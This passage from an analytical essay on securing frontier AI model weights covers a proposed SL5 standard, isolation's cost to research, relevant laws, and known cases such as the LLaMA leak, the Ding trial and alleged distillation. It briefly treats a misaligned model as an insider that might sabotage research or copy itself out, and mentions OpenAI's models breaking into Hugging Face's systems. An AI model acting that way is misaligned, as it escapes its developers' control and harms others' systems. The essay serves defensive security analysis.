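Nevo argues for a national sprint to SL5, starting with why companies will underinvest in security. A company bears only part of the harm when somebody compromises its model. For example, if a foreign government plants a backdoor in the model to use in a war, the company's profits don't suffer in peacetime. Competition makes this worse, because a developer that spends heavily on security falls behind those that don't. Anthropic gives nearly the same argument for why it can't commit to more, but Nevo concludes that the government should step in.

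Nevo wants the tools for SL5 to be ready so that a company or agency could adopt them quickly if a model turned out to be critical to national security, but does not ask companies to move to SL5 immediately. If that happened tomorrow, Nevo writes, the United States would be years away from being able to protect the model. The programme would run for two or three years and fund work on software, hardware, staff screening and buildings. Small pilot sites that only run finished models would come before any full-scale data centres, which would cost tens of billions of dollars.

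In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) turn this idea into a draft specification. They belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, which wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. Version 0.1, from March 2026, focuses on the measures that take longest to prepare. A company can't quickly rebuild a data centre to block radio emissions, and it can't add security features to chips that a manufacturer has already designed. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, memory isolation depends on a separate processor, and the threat models for commercial chips leave out physical attacks.

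The design puts all development work on a network with no connection to the outside. Inside it, the weights sit in "weight enclaves", each in a single building, where the machines run only code the company has tested and signed. Hardware limits how much data can leave an enclave, and larger transfers must go on encrypted disks. Traffic between buildings passes through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so a flaw in one doesn't expose it. The design sorts staff into five levels of sensitivity, and even people at the top level may not work alone in the most protected areas.

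Thiergart and colleagues also count the AI model itself as a possible insider, since a misaligned model (one that pursues goals its developers didn't intend) might sabotage research or copy itself out of the developer's systems. They expect defences against states to help considerably against misaligned models too, so a developer has a reason to want an enclave even if it doubts that any government will attack. The draft doesn't yet include measures specific to misaligned models.

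Security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft, though being thanked in it doesn't mean they endorse all of it. The companies' security teams evidently take SL5 seriously as an engineering problem, but neither company has committed to building it.

### The cost to research

Isolation slows research. For example, a limit on outgoing data delays legitimate transfers as well as theft. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model's weights take up two terabytes and that the enclave holding them lets out one megabyte per second. A thief would need about 23 days to copy the weights over the network, which gives the defenders time to notice. But a company that trains one model across several sites has to keep exchanging updates to the weights. Without compression, each full update is about as large as the weights, so it would also take about 23 days to send.

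Thiergart and colleagues accept that training across sites may prove infeasible under their rules. The only workaround they mention, which they call speculative, is to carry the updates between sites on disks once a day. They are also unsure whether any long-distance link can be secured against a state. If none can, a company might have to do all the training for its most sensitive models at one site.

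An isolated network may be more practical for the kind of company they have in mind, one that is close to automating AI research. They expect such a company to get more of its models' value from using them internally and less from selling access. Isolation interferes with research, but it would interfere even more with a service that millions of customers use over the internet.

There is little public evidence on how much isolated networks reduce productivity. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that after early discussions it doubted isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. It postponed the first phase of its project on them from May to September to work on more ordinary improvements. In October it reported that it had built prototype environments and was running real workloads in them to find out how much productivity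 would fall. It gave no figure for the loss, and it had not put much effort into the corresponding physical security. It plans to run some finished models in isolated environments soon.

Anthropic thinks its systems might be able to automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027, while the SL5 Task Force is aiming for SL5 in 2028 or 2029. If both are right, the models most worth stealing will exist for a year or more before anybody can defend them at SL5. Supporters of SL5 can argue that work on it should therefore have started earlier. A sceptic can answer that a company with only a year should spend it on improvements it can finish in that time.

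### Whether companies can do it alone

Anthropic (2026) explained why it had rewritten its policy that February by quoting RAND's 2024 judgement that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community. The need for that help is clearest in staff vetting, because a private employer can check references and interview people who know a candidate but can't consult intelligence files. Thiergart and colleagues describe their five staff levels as the closest a private employer can feasibly get to government clearance, and leave open whether this is good enough.

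Companies' need for help at SL5 doesn't explain why they are still around SL3. On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that security reviews placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below the third of RAND's five levels. According to Faisal, the newspaper got the rating from two unnamed people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify the report. Anthropic objected that RAND had done the assessments without access to its internal systems.

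That is a serious objection to the exact rating, since outsiders can't see most of what separates a company just below SL3 from one just above it. It matters less for the larger question, because Anthropic conceded in its August report that it could not reliably stop a capable state. The rating is also roughly what one would expect from a company that follows the 2025 standard, which has a gap on insiders. Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the National Security Council and has looked into how both companies protect their models, told the newspaper on the record that neither was "even fully at Rand SL-3".

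Rosen recommends much the same measures as the SL5 draft: isolating systems from outside networks, tightening control of suppliers and restricting what employees can access. Mehta (2026), who reports these recommendations in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, adds that they could slow the development of models. Rosen also wants the government to give companies classified threat assessments and specialist expertise. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who also held a senior post at the NSA, put more of the responsibility on the companies. She said they could do much more and "should frankly be required to".

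Neuberger has the stronger argument about the next step. Anthropic is right that no company can reach SL5 by itself, but it could defend against employees who have access to the weights without waiting for clearances or a government data centre. Many of the measures between SL3 and SL4 cost money and cause inconvenience but don't require state secrets. Beyond that, the case for spending tens of billions depends on how valuable the next models will be to a foreign state and how much productivity the companies would lose, which only they can measure.

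### What the law requires

Anthropic says governments have begun to require published frameworks for managing catastrophic risks, under California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice for AI developers. It addresses these requirements in documents separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy.

Under SB 53, which came into force in January 2026, a large developer has to describe how it protects unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer by internal or external parties. This covers every possible thief but doesn't require the developer to be able to stop any particular one. New York's law takes effect in January 2027 and also relies on published frameworks. The EU code is more specific. Signatories agree to state which threat actors their security is meant to stop, and the list must include insiders and non-state outsiders. Whether it must also include foreign governments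 depends on which attackers the developer expects, given what its models can do.

None of the three requires a developer to be able to stop a foreign intelligence service. California can fine a large developer that fails to follow its own framework. It could therefore fine a company that promised to keep out foreign spies and then neglected the measures it had described, but a company that openly left spies out of its plans would not have broken a promise.

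## What known cases show about who takes AI

No public report confirms that anyone stole the weights of a leading developer's closed model in 2025 or 2026. In the closest known cases, some people spread weights that a developer had shared with them, one engineer took confidential designs, and several companies allegedly copied a model's abilities by collecting its answers.

| Case | What they took | Apparent motive | Means | Anderson's group | RAND's category |
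|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2023 | Weights shared with approved researchers | Unknown, perhaps free access for all | A permitted download | Probably geeks | OC1 by skill, but with access |
| Mistral, 2024 | Compressed weights of an older model | Enthusiasm, according to Mistral | A customer's copy | Probably geeks | OC1 by skill, but with access |
| Google, 2022–23 | Designs for AI supercomputers | A start-up of the engineer's own | A staff login | Crooks (spies, according to prosecutors) | OC3, as an insider |
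| Six Chinese companies, since 2024 (alleged) | Answers from American models | Catching up with rivals | Customer accounts and proxies | Crooks, if it is a crime | Unclear |

### Two leaks of shared weights

In February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA, a family of language models, to researchers who applied for access. About a week later someone posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan. Meta sent takedown requests, but copies kept circulating. In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model from the French company Mistral to Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said an over-enthusiastic employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed copy of an old model.

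Neither leak required a break-in, because the developers had already given copies to people outside the company. The leakers are hard to place on RAND's scale because they needed no more skill or money than an OC1 attacker, but OC1 attackers start without access. Both developers had accepted some of this risk by handing out copies, so the leaks are weak evidence about how well a company can guard weights it keeps to itself. They are better evidence about what follows a leak, since one person with a copy was enough to make the model available to everyone, and Meta could not get it back.

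### The Google engineer

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential documents to a personal Google Cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. The documents described the custom chips Google uses to train and run large models, the network cards that let the chips communicate quickly, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer.

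Such designs are only useful to someone who can build a data centre, and Ding was looking for the money to build one. Around June 2022 he was discussing a job as chief technology officer of a young Chinese company, and by early 2023 he was setting up his own. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and adapting Google's technology. In December 2023 he downloaded the documents to his own computer, and he resigned less than two weeks later.

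Ding's resources were a staff login and an account with his employer's own cloud service. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reported that the judge, Vince Chhabria, called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". It still went on for about eleven months. Ding's lawyer told the jury that he had never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). If that is true, Google may not have lost much, but only because Ding did so little with the documents.

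In January 2026 the jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. To prove espionage, prosecutors had to show that he intended or knew the theft would benefit a foreign government. They pointed out that he had cited China's AI policies to investors and applied to a government-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai. They also argued that he meant to help two entities controlled by the Chinese state.

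On 20 August Chhabria threw out all seven espionage counts for lack of evidence and let the theft counts stand, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). On 1 September he sentenced Ding to a year minus one day in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller's (2026) *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. Ding is appealing against the conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

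In Anderson's terms, the prosecutors described a spy, while the judge described a crook. Both accounts fit RAND's OC3 category, because in both Google faced one employee with access and no team. Chhabria had ruled before the trial that prosecutors did not need to show that a foreign government had sponsored or coordinated the theft to prove espionage under the statute, according to Courthouse News.

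### The distillation accusations

Distillation means training one model on a stronger model's answers, which copies some of the stronger model's abilities without taking its weights. Developers also use it legitimately, for example to make a cheaper version of their own model. On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI.

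In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the agencies write that the six companies have extracted billions of tokens (word fragments) from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, in millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. The companies allegedly bought premium subscriptions in bulk, shared them among teams of developers, and sent requests through cloud providers and resellers that hide who is asking. When a provider blocked one route, their software automatically switched to another.

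Anthropic had published more precise figures in February. Just Security reports that, according to Anthropic, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used over 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages roughly 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach. The campaign would be much easier to detect across all the accounts than in any one of them, which is why the agencies want AI companies, cloud providers and resellers to compare their records.

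China rejects the accusations. Its commerce ministry called distillation a common and neutral technique and said some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The foreign ministry urged the United States not to make "unfounded accusations or smears", as quoted in ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). None of the six companies answered requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

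Some details of the American agencies' claims are doubtful. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled a list of models between late 2024 and mid-2025, but the list includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released at the end of September 2025. Their list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI gives away under a licence that allows almost any use. These problems don't refute the main accusation, which Anthropic and OpenAI had also made from their own observations. But the two companies compete with the firms they accuse, and outsiders can't inspect the account records.

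Anderson puts rival companies under crooks. The dispute is partly about whether these companies committed a crime, since the agencies mostly describe breaches of terms of use. The Edinburgh lecturers' version of the scheme, which counts competitors as "lawful operators", may fit better. On RAND's scale, a company of Alibaba's size could pay for an OC4 operation, but asking a chatbot millions of questions takes little of the expertise that separates RAND's categories. Keeping the weights on an isolated network wouldn't prevent this as long as the developer sells the model's answers.

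### Whether motive adds anything to capacity

The distillation case is good evidence that motive matters, because the accused companies gained access the same way customers do. Their aim, rather than their resources, is why a developer should worry about them more than about any other large customer. That aim also determines what needs protection. A company that wants to train a competing model can use large numbers of good answers about coding and mathematics, and the reasoning behind them. According to the agencies, Moonshot collected material on software engineering and mathematics, while MiniMax targeted Claude's and Gemini's reasoning.

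Motive also helps predict how often an attacker will come back. A rival that falls behind with every new release has a reason to return each time, while whoever leaked LLaMA had no reason to leak it twice. The agencies describe this pattern at Moonshot, which they say used GPT-4o for Kimi K2 and then Claude Fable 5 for Kimi K3. In the earlier calculation about repeated attempts, a rival like this has a large n.

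Knowing why people distil models is much less useful for judging a particular account. China-based users can't officially buy the American services, so a grey market of proxies called transfer stations serves them. Lawfare reports that the market's customers include professors, students, programmers and hobbyists as well as AI companies. Some intermediaries forge identity documents, and others travel to poorer countries to recruit real people who can pass an in-person check. A student and a distiller may therefore use the same proxy and both have false identity documents.

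The agencies advise detecting distillers by their behaviour instead, such as new accounts that immediately run at their maximum usage. They also advise companies to subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. The Next Web objects that ordinary customers flagged by mistake would get worse answers without knowing it. That harm is serious, and it is greatest where the proxies serve both students and distillers. A company could limit it by altering answers only when many linked accounts behave alike.

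The agencies write that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". As The Next Web notes, this is a weaker claim than saying the government directed them. Awareness changes little for a developer, since the questions arrive through the same proxies whether or not an official in Beijing knows about them. Direction would matter more, because a government that wanted the result badly enough could respond to a blocked account by bribing an employee or hacking a server. The developer would then have to defend those routes against a state as well. The developer would therefore want to know the motive, but probably can't find out.

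### Insiders with and without a state behind them

Ding's case supports treating insiders as a separate group, as Adkins and colleagues do. His access made up for his lack of money, staff and hacking skill, and Google would have needed the same controls on copying if he had been working for a foreign agency. The leaks of Meta's and Mistral's models also support this, although the people with access in those cases were outside the companies.

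A state can recruit an insider, who then becomes part of a state operation. American prosecutors say Saudi Arabia did this with two Twitter employees. On RAND's scale, the recruit would count towards OC4 or OC5, which include human intelligence, while an employee acting alone stays in OC3. This distinction is reasonable because a recruiter can provide guidance that Ding lacked. He stored stolen Google documents on Google's own servers, which an intelligence officer is unlikely to have advised. A coached employee could take less at a time, hide the evidence and know in advance which files to take.

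Both sides can be right if access is something an attacker has, rather than a kind of attacker. A spy, a criminal or a hobbyist may already have access, buy it or attack without it. A developer could then ask whether each possible attacker has access or could get it, and plan separately for an employee acting alone and one helped by an intelligence agency. Ding's case tests only defences against an employee acting alone, which is the easier problem. A company that could have caught him in the first week might still miss an agency's well-trained recruit.

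Neither scheme lists an AI model as an attacker, but in 2026 OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. One could still use RAND's definitions to rank such an attacker by the work it does. Anderson's groups are harder to apply because they depend on human motives such as money or curiosity. Whether a model is an insider also depends on which company it attacks. Thiergart and colleagues would count a misbehaving model as an insider at the company that runs it, but OpenAI's models were outsiders to Hugging Face.

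### How long a judgement of motive lasts

The Justice Department announced the Ding verdict as the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage, and an FBI official said that Ding had stolen the secrets "on behalf of China's government". The espionage convictions lasted less than seven months. In June 2025, well before the trial, Judge Chhabria had let the charges go ahead but wrote that the claim that Ding was trying to benefit China rather than himself "seems dubious", according to Law360's *USA v. Ding* (2024).

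Part of the difficulty was timing, because Ding uploaded files in the spring of 2023 but applied to the talent programme only late that year. According to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of Chinese economic espionage charges*, Chhabria called it a "real stretch" to conclude that Ding meant to benefit a Chinese state body when he uploaded them. In the acquittal order, quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), Chhabria wrote that nothing at the trial indicated that Ding's colleagues in China had government ties. People can copy documents for one reason and later find another use for them, so even if we know why someone took a file, we may not be able to predict where it ends up.

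On 19 October the American government imposed sanctions on Ding's company, on the Chinese investment firm MiraclePlus and on three entities connected with that firm. VOA's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) reports that the law behind the sanctions covers foreigners who engage in or benefit from significant theft of American trade secrets. The government could therefore impose the sanctions without settling whether Ding had meant to help the Chinese state.

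In September 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi agreed not to steal intellectual property by computer for commercial gain. Anderson wrote in a 2020 footnote to his chapter *Who Is the Opponent?* that "The Chinese have kept their promise". As evidence, he cited American firms doing business in China, which had ranked intellectual property second among their concerns in 2014 but now ranked it sixth. He also thought "IP theft" had always lumped together different things, including the theft of defence secrets and pressure on firms to hand over technology in return for access to the Chinese market.

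The ranking is weak support for the claim, because a concern can fall from second to sixth when others grow. Anderson is also less reassuring in the main text on the same page. He describes China as conducting industrial and commercial espionage, and mentions claims by Western agencies that China breaks into companies that manage other firms' computers. He adds in another footnote that one such break-in, at the Indian company Wipro, turned out to be the work of a criminal gang. The Equifax theft, by contrast, first appeared to be ordinary crime, but Chinese soldiers were later indicted for it.

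The recent AI cases don't prove that China has broken the 2015 promise. Ding was an employee, and the claim that he was linked to the state failed in court. The agencies accuse companies of distillation but say only that the government was likely aware of it. Still, a security engineer who read the footnote in 2020 and stopped worrying about Chinese commercial theft would have been unprepared for both. It would have been safer to assume that somebody in China would want a leading company's technology, without assuming who. That expectation has held up better than judgements about who was behind a particular theft, or on whose behalf.

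### The attackers nobody catches

Each of these cases became public because the people involved left evidence where others could find it. The leakers posted their files publicly. Ding stored documents with the company he was stealing from. The distillers had to send every question to the developer's service, which can record it. An agency that copied a model's weights and ran them quietly in its own data centre would not need to do any of these things afterwards.

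This makes the known cases a poor guide to how common each kind of attacker is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that insiders and states each carry out ten thefts, and that half of the insiders' thefts but only one in twenty of the states' become public. On average, five insider thefts and half a state theft would become public, so insiders would account for about 91% of the known cases but only half of all thefts.

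Nobody knows the real rates, but RAND's experts said most of the top state operations they knew of had stayed secret. The lack of a confirmed theft of closed weights is therefore only weak evidence that no state has stolen them. It is better evidence that nobody has stolen weights to sell or publish, since buyers and downloaders would probably have noticed.
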